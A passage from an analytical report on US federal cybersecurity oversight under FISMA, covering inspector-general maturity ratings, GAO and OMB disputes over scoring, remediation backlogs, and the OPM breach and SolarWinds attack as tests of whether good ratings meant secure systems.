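Scores are also hard to compare across years because the questionnaire kept changing. IGs scored 57 questions in FY 2021, only the 20 core questions in FY 2022, and 40 in FY 2023. Between FY 2021 and FY 2022, the share of agencies rated effective rose by 12 points for large agencies and fell by 9 points for small ones, and CIGIE linked both changes to the shorter list. Some of the increase from 5 to 8 in GAO's count may have the same cause.

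Agencies' scores in most functions rose over the four years, by about 11 percent for Detect and 12 percent for Recover, even though the share of agencies rated effective hardly changed. Identify was the exception, falling by nearly 5 percent. CIGIE attributed the drop partly to supply chain risk, which IGs left out of their ratings until FY 2022 to give agencies time to prepare.

CIGIE also tested which functions best predicted the overall rating. It used logistic regression, a method for estimating how the odds of a yes-or-no result change with some other quantity. For FY 2020 to FY 2022, it found that an agency was 3.32 times more likely to get an effective rating if its Protect score rose by one level. For Detect, the figure was 3.49, based on FY 2021 and FY 2022. It reported no similar effect for the other three functions.

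These multiples only make sense as changes in odds, since multiplying a 50 percent chance by 3.32 would give more than 100 percent. An agency with a 30 percent chance has odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 3.32 gives 1.42, a chance of about 59 percent.

The regression shows how IGs arrive at their ratings, not which functions keep attackers out. IGs build the overall rating from the function scores, so the two were bound to be related. The Respond score may have predicted little because most large agencies already did well on it. In FY 2020, IGs gave 15 of the 23 large civilian agencies a 4 for Respond but rated only 7 effective overall.

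More recent ratings are also mixed. Under the questions that OMB set for FY 2025 and reused for FY 2026, the Small Business Administration's IG rated the agency below the baseline in 9 of 10 domains, and NASA's IG rated NASA at level 3. At least one very small agency was rated effective, which fits the earlier pattern.

Large agencies often improve their scores slowly. According to GAO, in FY 2022 the Small Business Administration had reached level 4 in only one function, Respond, and NASA had reached it in none. The Department of Health and Human Services received the same five scores in FY 2022 as in FY 2021, none above level 3.

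### GAO's criticisms and OMB's response

In its 2022 report, GAO criticised the guidance for not saying when an IG should follow OMB's method and when to use a different one. At the time, OMB encouraged IGs to rate an agency effective if at least three of its five functions were at level 4 or above. GAO's other complaint was that a choice between effective and not effective is too crude. The scores in its two reports illustrate both problems:

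| Agency and fiscal year | Identify | Protect | Detect | Respond | Recover | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, 2020 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Effective |
| Energy, 2021 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Not effective |
| EPA, 2021 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Effective |
| Education, 2021 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Not effective |
| Justice, 2020 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Not effective |
| Office of Personnel Management, 2020 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | Not effective |

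The Department of Energy's overall rating fell from effective to not effective even though its function scores didn't change. For FY 2020, its IG had looked beyond the metrics and relied on other reviews, which had found no systemic problems. The Department of Justice got the same overall rating as the Office of Personnel Management despite much better scores, because Justice was one function short of OMB's threshold.

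For FY 2020, Homeland Security's IG told OMB that the department was effective because it had reached level 4 in three functions, but the published scores showed level 4 in only two. An official explained that the IG had based the rating on raw scores rather than the final assessments.

These cases are not typical of the large agencies. Of the 69 ratings in GAO's tables for FY 2020 to FY 2022, 64 match OMB's three-function rule. The other five are Energy and Homeland Security in FY 2020 and the EPA in all three years. In each of those five, the IG used its discretion to rate the agency effective when the rule would have rated it not effective.

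OMB rejected both of GAO's recommendations in 2022. It argued that telling IGs when to depart from the standard method would complicate the audits and might limit their independence, and that adding levels to the rating scale would not add clarity. GAO replied that it wanted clearer instructions, not less freedom for IGs. Most of the IG officials who gave their views liked the idea of graduated ratings.

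They were less keen on a Department of Labor proposal to treat level 3 as effective, because agencies might then lose their incentive to automate and measure. An official at Health and Human Services worried that a "not effective" rating on the binary scale might encourage attacks.

OMB later agreed to clarify the guidance, and GAO has closed that recommendation as implemented, crediting the FY 2025 guidance with encouraging IGs to use a single method based on their agency's risks. This seems generous to me, because the FY 2025 metrics still let an IG find a programme effective below level 4, and the guidance does not set out when that would be wrong. The recommendation for a more precise scale was still open in August 2026, and OMB has told GAO that it does not plan to act on it.

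GAO's 2024 report also assessed the metrics themselves. Half of the CIO offices at the 24 large agencies, and 10 of the 23 IGs who answered, believed the metrics do not always accurately evaluate an agency's security programme. Fifteen CIO offices and nine IGs wanted the metrics to focus more on risk and less on compliance.

One CIO's office described an agency with ten systems. Nine consist of a single server each and encrypt their stored data. The tenth consists of 100,000 devices with sensitive data and does not encrypt its stored data. The agency can truthfully report that 90 percent of its systems encrypt stored data, although fewer than 1 percent of its devices do. This is a CIO metric, but IGs use some CIO metrics as supporting guidance for their own questions.

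GAO recommended that OMB tie both sets of metrics to performance goals, account for agency size, workforce problems and risk, and add metrics on the causes of ineffective programmes. IGs at 21 of the 24 agencies had cited problems with management accountability as a cause, and IGs at 19 had cited a lack of resources. OMB objected to separate metrics for agencies of different sizes because they would make agencies harder to compare. In January 2025 it said it was taking action but gave no details, and both recommendations were still open when GAO last updated their status in February 2025.

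For FY 2025, OMB and CIGIE ran a trial in the background of a scoring formula that gives extra weight to eight "foundational" questions on governance, inventories and the likely effects of disruption. The formula doubles the foundational score, adds the score for the 16 remaining core questions, and divides the total by three. If each score is a simple average, each foundational question has four times the weight of each of the others.

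The reasoning is sound, because an agency can't patch a computer it doesn't know it owns. But if OMB adopted the formula, two-thirds of the score would come from questions about planning and record-keeping, and questions about patching or secure logins would count for less.

### Security or the management of security

The maturity levels mostly describe how an organisation manages itself. An agency moves up by writing policies, following them, measuring the results and making changes. Some of the FY 2025 questions are entirely about management. To reach level 4 on roles and responsibilities, for instance, an agency must include security objectives in the performance assessments of staff with significant security duties.

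Other questions depend more on the state of the defences. On the question about how ordinary users log in, an agency reaches level 4 only if all of them use strong authentication, such as a federal identity card, wherever it applies. A 4 on this question is therefore much better evidence of security than a 4 on roles and responsibilities, but both enter the IG's average as a 4.

Homeland Security's scores show how much management can affect the result. In FY 2020 the department fell to level 1 for Recover because the post of contingency planning manager was vacant. The vacancy was a weakness, but it did not show whether staff could restore the department's systems. The Coast Guard, which is part of the department, started sending its security reports to the Department of Defense in 2019. This lowered the department's scores that year because senior officials could not monitor controls consistently.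 For FY 2020 the IG left the Coast Guard out, and the department's scores for Identify and Detect rose from level 1 to level 4.

There is also evidence that the scores pick up real weaknesses. CIGIE compared them with OMB's summaries of technical assessments of high-value assets, the systems that matter most to the government. In both FY 2021 and FY 2022, the five most common findings from those assessments concerned configuration management, including missing patches, unencrypted communications and insecure default settings. IGs gave some of their lowest scores for secure settings and patching. This agreement is some evidence that the metrics show where agencies in general are weak, but it does not show that an agency with a higher overall score is harder to break into.

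Some officials doubted that a high score means good security. One at the General Services Administration, which itself does well on these evaluations, told GAO that because inspectors general work differently, agencies with weaker security can score higher than agencies with stronger "real-world security programs". An official at the Department of Homeland Security said that an agency could meet every requirement and still manage its risks badly.

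Still, officials at all 24 large agencies said that FISMA had improved their security programmes, 14 to a great extent and 10 to a moderate extent. They had an interest in saying so, but many also criticised the process. Officials at seven agencies wanted less frequent audits. At the Department of Education, findings arrived in October or November, staff wrote a plan in December, and the next audit began in February. Staff had little time to fix problems between audits, so auditors kept finding the same ones.

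IGs can reasonably score how well an agency manages its security, because a test of a control shows only whether it worked on the day of the test. A well-managed agency is more likely to notice if the control stops working six months later. A maturity score of 4 is fair evidence that an agency can find and fix its own weaknesses. It is weaker evidence that the agency has fixed them, and even weaker evidence that its defences would stop a capable attacker.

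IGs have few results from attempted break-ins to help them judge the defences themselves. According to GAO, only 13 of the 23 large civilian agencies had a red team, a group authorised to imitate a real attacker, in FY 2022. Red teams tested 318 of the agencies' 6,218 systems that year, or about 5 percent.

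## What happens after the reports are filed

An inspector general (IG) can find a weakness but can't make the agency fix it. The Congressional Research Service's *SBA's Office of Inspector General and Its Relationship with Congress* lists the main powers of the Small Business Administration's IG, which include access to records and the power to subpoena documents, but not the power to order fixes. The IG must also tell the agency head and Congress about serious problems and progress in fixing them.

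Pressure to act has to come from elsewhere. OMB can apply it through its guidance and its role in the budget. Congress can question officials, change the law or change an agency's funding. GAO can investigate and make recommendations, but it needs the agencies' records. In a September 2026 review of six agencies, GAO could not establish how much access DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had to their systems, or whether security rules had been followed. The agencies had withheld records, and two of them challenged GAO's authority to investigate, according to *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

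### How OMB condenses the answers

The CIO questionnaire for FY 2019 had 69 metrics. With 96 agencies reporting, OMB could have received about 6,600 answers, and many more if each part of a question is counted separately. OMB and the Department of Homeland Security reduced each agency's answers to a single overall rating, using a process they developed after a 2017 executive order on cybersecurity.

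OMB's *FISMA FY 2019 Annual Report to Congress* (2020) explains the method. OMB sorted the metrics into areas such as system authorization, remote access and intrusion detection, and grouped the areas under the functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. It combined Respond and Recover because an earlier revision had left few questions on either. Each agency then received one of three ratings:

- **High risk:** basic policies, processes and tools are missing or not widely enough deployed.
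- **At risk:** some essential ones are in place, but significant gaps remain.
- **Managing risk:** the agency has the required policies, procedures and tools and actively manages its risks.

The report does not give the cut-offs between these ratings, so a reader can't tell whether an agency barely reached the top one. Each agency gets a short summary with its CIO rating, the IG's maturity levels, an incident count, and a few paragraphs each from the CIO and the IG.

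### Two measures of the same programmes

OMB's ratings rose quickly after FY 2017, while the IGs' ratings of the large civilian agencies, which GAO compiled, hardly moved.

| Fiscal year | Agencies OMB rated "managing risk" | Large civilian agencies IGs rated effective, out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 6 |
| 2018 | 62 | 6 |
| 2019 | 72 | 5 |

Based on SC Media's total of 96 agencies, OMB rated 75 percent of agencies as managing risk in FY 2019, while IGs rated 22 percent of the large ones effective. OMB's first assessment under the executive order had put roughly three-quarters of agencies at risk or at high risk, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*.

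Part of the gap comes from counting different agencies. OMB's total includes dozens of small ones, which IGs tend to rate more favourably. But this can't explain the whole gap. In OMB's own report, the median IG score across 84 agencies, large and small, was level 3 in all five functions, which is below the level OMB treats as effective.

The two ratings also use different standards. An agency can earn OMB's best rating, "managing risk", once it has the required tools and uses them, which is close to what IGs call level 3. An IG could therefore rate the same agency "not effective" in the same year, and both ratings could be accurate.

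The Advisory Council on Historic Preservation, a very small agency, shows how much OMB and IG ratings can differ. For FY 2019, OMB rated it "managing risk" in the Identify function and "at risk" overall. Its IG rating was level 1, the lowest, in all five functions. The council said it scanned for weaknesses daily and mapped its network in real time. Both assessments could be accurate, since a few capable technicians can run good tools without writing the formal policies that IGs look for.

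Counting agencies also doesn't show how much equipment is covered. One government-wide target for FY 2019 was for each agency to cover at least 95 percent of its hardware with tools that detect unauthorized devices. Seventy-three agencies met it, but average coverage across the government was only 70 percent, because the agencies that missed the target owned so much of the hardware. For two other targets, OMB counted some small agencies as meeting them because they had no systems of the relevant kind.

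Comparing the same 23 large agencies on both measures removes the effect of agency size. Between FY 2018 and FY 2020, the number that reported meeting at least seven of the ten government-wide targets rose from 12 to 20, according to GAO. The number that IGs rated effective rose from 6 to 7. The targets mostly measured how widely an agency had deployed certain protections, and wider deployment is a real improvement. But Congress could learn very little from a rise in self-reported coverage about whether an independent evaluator would find the programme effective.

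In May 2024 OMB launched a public progress report that scores agencies in points. Four of the five functions are worth 15 points each, and Protect has a different weight, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *OMB launches progress report to provide public-facing data on agency compliance* (2024). If the total is 100, Protect is worth 40. This scoring seems inconsistent with OMB's refusal, repeated five months earlier, to adopt a finer scale for the IGs' overall ratings.

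### From finding to closure

After an IG makes a recommendation, the agency says whether it agrees and, if so, when it expects to finish the fix. Agency staff make the fix and send evidence to the IG, who checks it before closing the recommendation. The best check repeats the test that found the weakness. For example, if former employees could still log in, the IG would check a new list of departed employees for active accounts, not just read the new procedure for closing accounts.

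Agencies can also reject an IG's recommendations. The Department of Health and Human Services accepted five of its IG's recommendations for FY 2024 but rejected a sixth, to finish implementing a cybersecurity risk strategy, according to Healthcare IT News (*OIG again deems HHS' infosec program ineffective*). The department can reject the recommendation again if the IG repeats it the next year.

The SBA is an example of how a backlog builds up. In SBA OIG's *Fiscal Year 2025 Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026), the IG made 17 new recommendations while 13 from four earlier evaluations were still open, leaving the agency with 30 to address. Across all subjects, the agency had 174 open IG recommendations at the end of 2025, according to SBA OIG's *Open Recommendations*. It may have made more progress on some of these than the count reflects, because the IG was still reviewing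 its updates.

GAO has also made recommendations to OMB, including one about CyberStat reviews, the meetings OMB used to hold to go over an agency's security problems and help fix them. In July 2019, GAO reported that the number of agencies OMB met had fallen from 24 in FY 2016 to 3 in FY 2018. It recommended more meetings for agencies that needed them, and OMB generally agreed. In 2021, OMB held 11 CyberStat meetings "on various topics" and worked with Homeland Security to update the document describing the programme. GAO verified this and closed the recommendation as implemented.

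It was fair for GAO to close the recommendation, since OMB had done what GAO asked. But GAO confirmed only that the meetings took place, not that they made any agency more secure. Also, 11 meetings on various topics may be weaker oversight than reviews with 24 agencies.

A fix can also lapse. GAO had confirmed in FY 2016 that OMB had added metrics on security plans, but the 2019 report found that the IG questions did not include a question on security plans for individual systems. OMB then added that question, and GAO closed that recommendation too.

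GAO's 2022 report gives the status of several large sets of recommendations as of March 2022. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had already finished by January 2021.

| Subject | Date of GAO's report | Recommendations | Implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses at the CDC | June 2018 | 195 | 195 |
| Managing cyber risk, 23 agencies and OMB | July 2019 | 58 | 34 |
| Authorizing cloud services | December 2019 | 25 | 5 |
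| Homeland Security's process for issuing directives | February 2020 | 4 | 4 |
| Basic security practices at the Department of Defense | April 2020 | 7 | 0 |
| Government-wide network monitoring | August 2020 | 15 | 2 |

Excluding the CDC, agencies had implemented 45 of 109 recommendations, or 41 percent. The CDC's impressive result may be partly due to the type of recommendations it received. All but 11 of its 195 recommendations called for specific technical repairs, such as installing patches or tightening firewall rules. An engineer can complete such a repair and an auditor can check it, but it is much harder to agree on when a department has established a proper strategy for managing risk. The CDC also had only itself to organise, while some of the other sets of recommendations involved many agencies.

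### How long the results take

OMB's annual report to Congress is often late. The FY 2018 report was due March 1, 2019, but OMB had not submitted it when GAO published its review that July. The OMB report became public on August 16, according to Federal News Network's *Agency cybersecurity incidents grew by almost 10% last year*. The FY 2019 and FY 2020 reports came out in May 2020 and May 2021, and OMB issued the FY 2022 report on May 1, 2023, as GAO notes.

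The latest report with a confirmed date is OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report* (2024), which covers FY 2023. It went to Congress in June 2024, according to Government Executive's *Feds saw more cyberattacks but better detection last year, FISMA report says* (2024). OMB may have issued the FY 2024 report in April 2025.

The publication dates of individual IG reports vary even more. For FY 2025, the OPM Office of the Inspector General published its audit on November 24, 2025, less than four months after IG scores were due. The SBA's came out in May 2026 and the EPA's in July. The Defense Department's IG also published in July, but as an advisory that left out the overall rating. The EPA's audit came out more than nine months after the fiscal year ended, while its previous one, dated April 2, 2025, took about six months. That earlier audit found level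 4 on 30 of 37 metrics (EPA OIG, 2025).

Publication can also be delayed after the audit is finished. The accounting firm KPMG dated its report on the FBI September 17, 2025, but DOJ OIG (2026) did not publish it until April 2026. An IG may need time to remove details that would help an attacker, although OPM's example suggests that this does not have to take seven months.

The delays matter more to Congress and the public than to OMB, which has the IG scores by August, or to an agency's managers, who usually learn of the findings well before publication. A congressional committee that relied on the EPA's public report would have been reading about FY 2025 when auditors elsewhere were finishing their work on FY 2026.

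### What a bad rating can lead to

OMB has the strongest formal powers. FISMA lets it enforce compliance under 40 U.S.C. § 11303 by recommending a smaller technology budget for an agency or restricting money that Congress has already approved. In the FY 2025 guidance, Young wrote that OMB would continue to use the budget process to assess whether agencies were following its priorities.

There is little public evidence that OMB uses these powers to punish agencies for poor ratings. The "Driving Agency Accountability" section of its FY 2019 report covers spending data, directives and better metrics. The report does not mention any agency that lost money or control of its systems because of a poor rating. OMB may apply pressure privately during budget talks, but outsiders can't count those cases.

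OMB has also struggled to enforce simpler requirements. It told agencies to complete inventories of their networked devices, such as building controls and laboratory equipment, by September 2024. Two years later, 7 of 22 large civilian agencies had no inventory and only 7 met all of OMB's requirements, according to GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026). GAO partly blamed OMB, which had not issued updated guidance for FY 2026, leaving agencies without a timetable or a clear reason to prioritize the work.

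CISA's binding operational directives are more specific. Homeland Security issued one in FY 2019, along with one emergency directive. The binding directive gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix flaws one level less severe. It replaced a 2015 directive that had allowed 30 days for critical flaws and, according to OMB, had substantially reduced the number left open longer than that. These directives respond to threats and known flaws rather than to bad FISMA ratings, so even agencies whose IGs rate them effective have to follow them.

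CISA's binding operational directives are also less binding than their name implies. More than 75 percent of federal civilian agencies missed a CISA deadline for securing their cloud software (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*). Homeland Security's inspector general concluded that CISA has no power to make agencies comply. The 2015 directive probably worked better because CISA scanned the systems itself and sent agencies a weekly report, so each agency could see its overdue repairs and knew that CISA could see them too.

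Congress mostly responds to the reports with publicity. In the 2000s a House committee used agencies' FISMA reports to grade them each year. It gave the government as a whole a D+ for 2005, when agencies reported certifying 85 percent of their systems. Since 2015 the House oversight committee has published a scorecard about twice a year on how agencies manage technology, and later editions have included a cybersecurity grade based partly on IG ratings.

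The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee published its own review, *America's Data Still At Risk*, in August 2021. It cited that review, along with GAO's findings from 2022 and 2024, in a later report on proposed legislation. Congress can also hold hearings, as the Senate did in 2009 on agencies' security paperwork. A hearing can embarrass an agency head, but it doesn't stop the agency from running its systems.

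### Candour and repeat findings

There is a good case for using the reports to inform rather than punish, because OMB learns most of what it knows about weaknesses from the people responsible for them. If an office lost its budget for reporting a long list of open repairs, its staff would have a reason to write a shorter one, and OMB would know less. Similarly, an engineer who expects help from the agency's IG is more likely to point out a problem that the auditors have missed.

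Fines or budget cuts could also make security worse. The SBA spent $16.3 million on cybersecurity in FY 2019, the least of the 24 large agencies, and losing some of that money would not help it close 30 recommendations.

The argument against the FISMA cycle is that many agencies get the same bad result year after year. GAO's tables show that 14 of the 23 large civilian agencies were rated not effective in FY 2020, FY 2021 and FY 2022. The Department of Veterans Affairs received the same five function scores in all three years: level 4 for Respond and level 2 for everything else. In September 2026 the Internal Revenue Service's watchdog credited the agency with some improvements but again rated its cyber programme not effective (Bracken 2026, *Despite upgrades, IRS cyber program still 'not effective,' watchdog says*).

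Some of these agencies will have improved in ways that a whole-number score can't show. Even so, three years is long enough for a department to fix at least some of what its IG has found. Money isn't always the main obstacle, either. When GAO asked IGs what made programmes ineffective, seven called management accountability a significant factor, and only four said the same about resources.

Agencies have reported repairs they had not made and given OMB figures that their own IGs disputed, even though they faced no penalties for poor results. A public target or grade is enough to make officials want to report good numbers.

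A better approach would be to impose consequences on agencies for failing to fix weaknesses rather than for reporting them. Agencies' plans of action and milestones already contain most of the information needed. OMB could act when an agency repeatedly misses its repair dates without a good reason, or when a retest shows that a weakness reported as closed still exists. Agencies might respond by choosing later dates, so someone outside the agency would have to approve the dates for fixing the most serious weaknesses.

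The FISMA approach may suit AI developers better than it suits agencies. The government can't stop paying veterans' benefits because the department that pays them was rated 2 out of 5 for security, so any threat to shut down the department's systems is hard to believe. A regulator could more easily delay the release of a new AI model until the developer had fixed the problem and an auditor had retested it. But a developer also has more to lose by being honest, because its customers, investors and competitors may read what it admits.

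## Did good ratings mean secure systems?

The FISMA cycle's reports can be compared with what attackers managed to do in two large breaches. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had received bad audits for years before it disclosed in 2015 that intruders had taken records on millions of people. In 2020, attackers used SolarWinds software to enter nine federal agencies. One of them, the Department of Energy, had an effective rating from its inspector general.

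### Warnings and breaches at OPM

OPM manages the federal workforce and, at the time, also handled background investigations for security clearances. Michael Esser, who was in charge of the IG's audits, traced the IG's warnings back to FY 2007 in *Statement of Michael R. Esser* (2015). SecurityWeek, reporting on a later House investigation, dates the first warnings to at least 2005. The numbers of people in the timeline below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2015) and an OPM statement (2015).

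| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| FY 2007 | The IG reports a material weakness because OPM lacks security policies and procedures |
| FY 2009 | The IG extends the finding to the lack of a central team to enforce such policies |
| FY 2010 | The IG adds a material weakness for poor authorization files, and drops it by FY 2012 after improvements |
| March 2014 | OPM learns of an intrusion and starts planning a new network |
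| November 12, 2014 | The IG reports 11 systems without valid authorization and advises OPM to consider shutting such systems down |
| April 2015 | OPM detects another intrusion |
| June 4, 2015 | OPM announces a breach of personnel records affecting about 4.2 million people |
| July 9, 2015 | OPM announces that the theft of background-investigation records affects 21.5 million people |
| September 23, 2015 | OPM raises its count of people with stolen fingerprints from 1.1 million to 5.6 million |

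A material weakness is a flaw so severe that the agency can't adequately protect its data. OPM's programme offices ran their own systems, and the people responsible for security there often had another full-time job and no security background. Many controls remained unfinished or untested, and OPM failed various FISMA metrics year after year.

According to the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* (2014), 21 systems needed a new authorization that year, and 11 of them, almost a quarter of OPM's 47 major systems, did not get one on time. Two of the 11 hosted more than 65 percent of the systems OPM ran itself, and two others belonged to the office that handled background investigations. Another belonged partly to the inspector general, whose staff used it to track audit recommendations.

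The auditors thought one of the main causes was that running a system without authorization had no consequences. They recommended judging system owners partly on FISMA compliance and asked the director to consider shutting down the unauthorized systems.

OPM replied that its managers would keep authorizations current and avoid "interruptions to OPM's mission and operations". It disagreed that the problem was a material weakness, and said it might need extensions while it rebuilt its network. This was partly reasonable, since OPM would otherwise have to pay to assess systems it was about to replace. But the IG's office expected the rebuilding to take a long time and wanted the assessments to continue. OPM did not shut down any of the systems.

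At a U.S. House hearing in June 2015, OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, took responsibility for that decision and said she had to consider all the work that the systems supported. She also said that the intruders were already in the network when the IG gave the advice, although OPM did not know it then. A shutdown in November 2014 therefore couldn't have kept them out, but it might have limited what they took. After the breach, OPM took its online system for background-investigation forms out of service to improve its security, so shutting down an important system was possible.

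The IG also found a weakness more closely related to the attack than the missing authorizations. The intruders reportedly logged in with the credentials of an employee of KeyPoint, a contractor that did background checks. OMB had told agencies to require identity cards for login on all federal systems by the start of FY 2012. Three years later, more than 95 percent of OPM's workstations required a card to reach the network, but none of its 47 major applications did. Anyone who saw only the first figure would have thought the work was almost finished. If the applications had also required a card, a stolen username and password would not have been enough to open them.

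The missing authorizations are weaker evidence. According to a later IG report quoted in GovConWire's *2 Years After Massive Data Breach, OPM Still Has IT Vulnerabilities* (2017), a system without a valid authorization isn't necessarily insecure, but it has a much higher risk of containing undiscovered flaws. Some of the OPM records that intruders reached were also outside the agency's own network, in a data centre at the Department of the Interior, so an audit of OPM alone could not have covered all the defences that mattered.

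The IG's staff worked on the 2014 audit from April to September without discovering the intruders, which is understandable because a FISMA audit is not a search for intruders. In the audit report, the IG reduced the finding on OPM's security management from a material weakness to a less serious "significant deficiency", largely because OPM planned to add security officers. OPM had approved and funded ten more, but only four were in place, and they covered 17 systems. The IG promised to restore the more serious finding if OPM did not follow through. By Archuleta's account, intruders were already inside when OPM received this better assessment.

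The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), written by the staff of its Republican majority, concluded that the breach was preventable and that OPM's leaders had failed to heed the IG's repeated recommendations. It is hard to prove that better security would have stopped these attackers, but the audits support the second conclusion. The IG had seen the weak logins and incomplete equipment lists but had no power to order repairs, and nobody with that power made OPM fix the problems in time.

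The breaches brought quicker action. In June 2015, OMB gave agencies 30 days to speed up patching of critical flaws, tighten rules for administrators' accounts and move faster on stronger logins. Archuleta stepped down. But OPM fell further behind on authorizing its systems, because it had paused the process while it rebuilt its network. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit FY 2015* counted up to 23 major systems without an authorization.

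OPM later hurried to assess its systems. According to GovConWire, the IG found that the assessors did not have enough accurate and complete information to judge the risks, and that OPM had not tested its networks thoroughly. An agency that rushes its assessments can improve its authorization rate without learning much about its security.

### The same agency in 2025

In November 2025, ten years after the breaches, the OPM Office of the Inspector General still rated the agency's security programme poorly, at level 2 with an average score of 2.49. OPM's own monitoring had found more than 740 controls on 35 systems that were missing or only partly in place, but the agency had just 208 open repair plans. OPM said it now tracked only significant findings to reduce paperwork. That may be a good use of staff time, but the plans no longer cover all the weaknesses OPM knows about.

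Of 55 OPM systems, 19 did not meet the most basic federal standard for logging, more than three years after OMB's deadline. Investigators need logs to work out what an intruder did. OPM aimed for level 5 in detecting and analysing incidents, but the IG rated it level 2 because of the missing logs. OPM replied that it already collected logs from its most important systems and its financial ones, and would add the rest by the end of FY 2026. It was also overdue in testing six recovery plans, two of them for high-value systems.

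The audit also records progress on problems from 2014. Ordinary users and administrators now had strong authentication, and the IG gave OPM level 3 for both. OPM had a complete inventory of its systems, which earned level 4, and reported all of its hardware to the government's monitoring programme. These changes address some of the weaknesses that mattered most in 2015, but the average score alone doesn't show them.

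Some low scores were for missing documents. OPM got level 1 for its software inventory because it had not finished writing the procedures, although it told the IG that it tracked all its software by hand. A written procedure would make the inventory more reliable, especially when staff leave. But level 1 would lead most readers to think OPM had no inventory at all.

### SolarWinds and the ratings

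Many agencies monitored their networks with Orion, a SolarWinds program. According to GAO, attackers entered SolarWinds' network in September 2019. In February 2020, they began adding hidden code to a file that later went out with Orion updates. The code gave them a way into the computers of customers who installed the update. Nearly 18,000 customers received it, and the attackers chose a smaller number of valuable ones to spy on. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a separate review of the government's response, attributed the attack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

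Carolyn Maloney, then chair of the House Oversight Committee, said the attackers entered nine federal agencies (*Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response*, House Oversight Committee Democrats, 2022). She did not name them, but GAO gives the Departments of Energy and Justice as examples. For FY 2020, Energy was rated effective and Justice was not, even though Justice had the better scores.

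Two agencies are too few to test the ratings, and a full list of the nine would not help much. Seven of the 23 large civilian agencies were rated effective, including Energy, which the attackers entered. The best case for the ratings would be that all nine breached agencies were among the 23 and Energy was the only one of them rated effective. But if the attackers had picked nine of the 23 at random, they would still have hit at most one agency rated effective about 12 percent of the time. They also didn't pick at random, since they needed agencies that used Orion and had information worth stealing.

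The IGs' question on software flaws could not have exposed the danger, because agencies score well on it by installing updates quickly. That is normally good practice, but this update carried the attack, so an agency that installed it promptly would have let the attackers in sooner.

The question on supply chain risk sounds more relevant, although IGs left it out of their ratings until FY 2022. OPM earned level 3 on this question in 2025 by having a strategy and contract terms for suppliers, tools that gave it some view of its suppliers' own suppliers, and statements from suppliers about their controls. SolarWinds did not know that its updates contained the hidden code, so it could have honestly signed such a statement without making its customers any safer.

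A customer could have caught the code only by examining the update very closely or noticing what it did after installation. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* credits the discovery to FireEye, a private security firm, rather than to a large federal department. FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020. Microsoft then told several agencies that attackers had breached their unclassified systems.

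The metrics could have been more useful for limiting the damage. An agency with an accurate software inventory can quickly find every copy of Orion, and one with good logs can check what the intruders reached. Many agencies seem to have had trouble checking. According to SC Media, only nine could confidently say whether the activity had occurred on their networks. IGs can test inventories and logs, so a good score in these areas could give Congress some evidence of how well an agency would cope with a compromised supplier.

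SolarWinds was also an unusually sophisticated attack. A senior Defense Department official told Congress in 2018 that experts thought basic security practices could defeat about 90 percent of cyberattacks. If that estimate is even roughly right, a programme that gets agencies to patch their computers and strengthen their logins is worth having, even though it would not have stopped SolarWinds.

### Testing the controls directly

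The best way to check a rating is to test the controls. OPM, for example, had a process for installing operating-system updates on every device each week, but when its Office of the Inspector General scanned a sample of servers for the 2014 audit, it found many that had not received their updates on time. The auditors also scanned the standard setup for staff computers and found nothing wrong with it.

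OPM staff told the auditors that they scanned all servers for weaknesses every month, but the auditors could not get evidence of this for every server. Esser later testified that some scans had failed because the tools lacked the right login credentials, and some servers had not been scanned at all. OPM also had a tool for spotting possible attacks, but it received data from only 80 percent of OPM's major systems. An auditor who accepted the policies and the interviews would have thought OPM's defences were much better than they were.

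But such tests were only part of the work. In both 2014 and 2025, the auditors relied to some extent on data from OPM's own computers, which they did not have time to verify. They also chose their samples by judgement rather than at random.

GAO has found similar gaps by checking agencies' records. In 2020, it examined 32 systems at the Department of Housing and Urban Development to find out which outside organisations processed or shared their sensitive information. For 23 of them, it identified organisations that the department had not reported. The same year, it reviewed a scorecard that the Department of Defense intended to use for its FISMA reporting, and found no information for 53 of the 69 CIO metrics. The housing department's case shows that an agency can leave things out because it doesn't know about them. Anyone could have found the gaps in the Defense scorecard by comparing it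 with the list of metrics.

Attempted break-ins would be stronger evidence, but too few are on record to check the ratings against. Red teams tested only about 5 percent of the large civilian agencies' systems in FY 2022. For a fair comparison, the same team would have to attack similar systems at well-rated and badly rated agencies, with the same time and starting access. Even then, a failed attempt would not prove that a system is secure, because the testers may only have run out of time.

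Technical assessments of high-value systems come closer to testing the ratings. CIGIE reported that their most common findings match the areas where IGs give low scores. But CIGIE compared patterns across the whole government, and testing the ratings would require comparing each agency's rating with the assessments of its own systems.

Senate investigators examined eight agencies in 2019 and returned to them in 2021. According to CBS News, the 2021 report found that every agency had failed to give Congress the legally required certification that it had put certain protections in place, including encryption of sensitive data, multi-factor authentication and limits on what each user can access. An agency could have had all the protections and still failed to certify them, though it would have had little reason not to sign. Because the investigators, like the IGs, were largely checking compliance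 with FISMA, their report is not a separate test of whether the ratings predict break-ins.

### Why incident counts mislead

GAO published both ratings and incidents in its 2022 report but did not test whether agencies with better ratings had fewer incidents. A rough comparison for FY 2020 makes the ratings look like a poor guide to incidents. OMB described six major incidents that year, and three of them were at the Department of Homeland Security, which had an effective rating.

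| Agency | IG rating, FY 2020 | What happened | People potentially affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Effective | The department sent personal information to a vendor by mistake | 307,000 |
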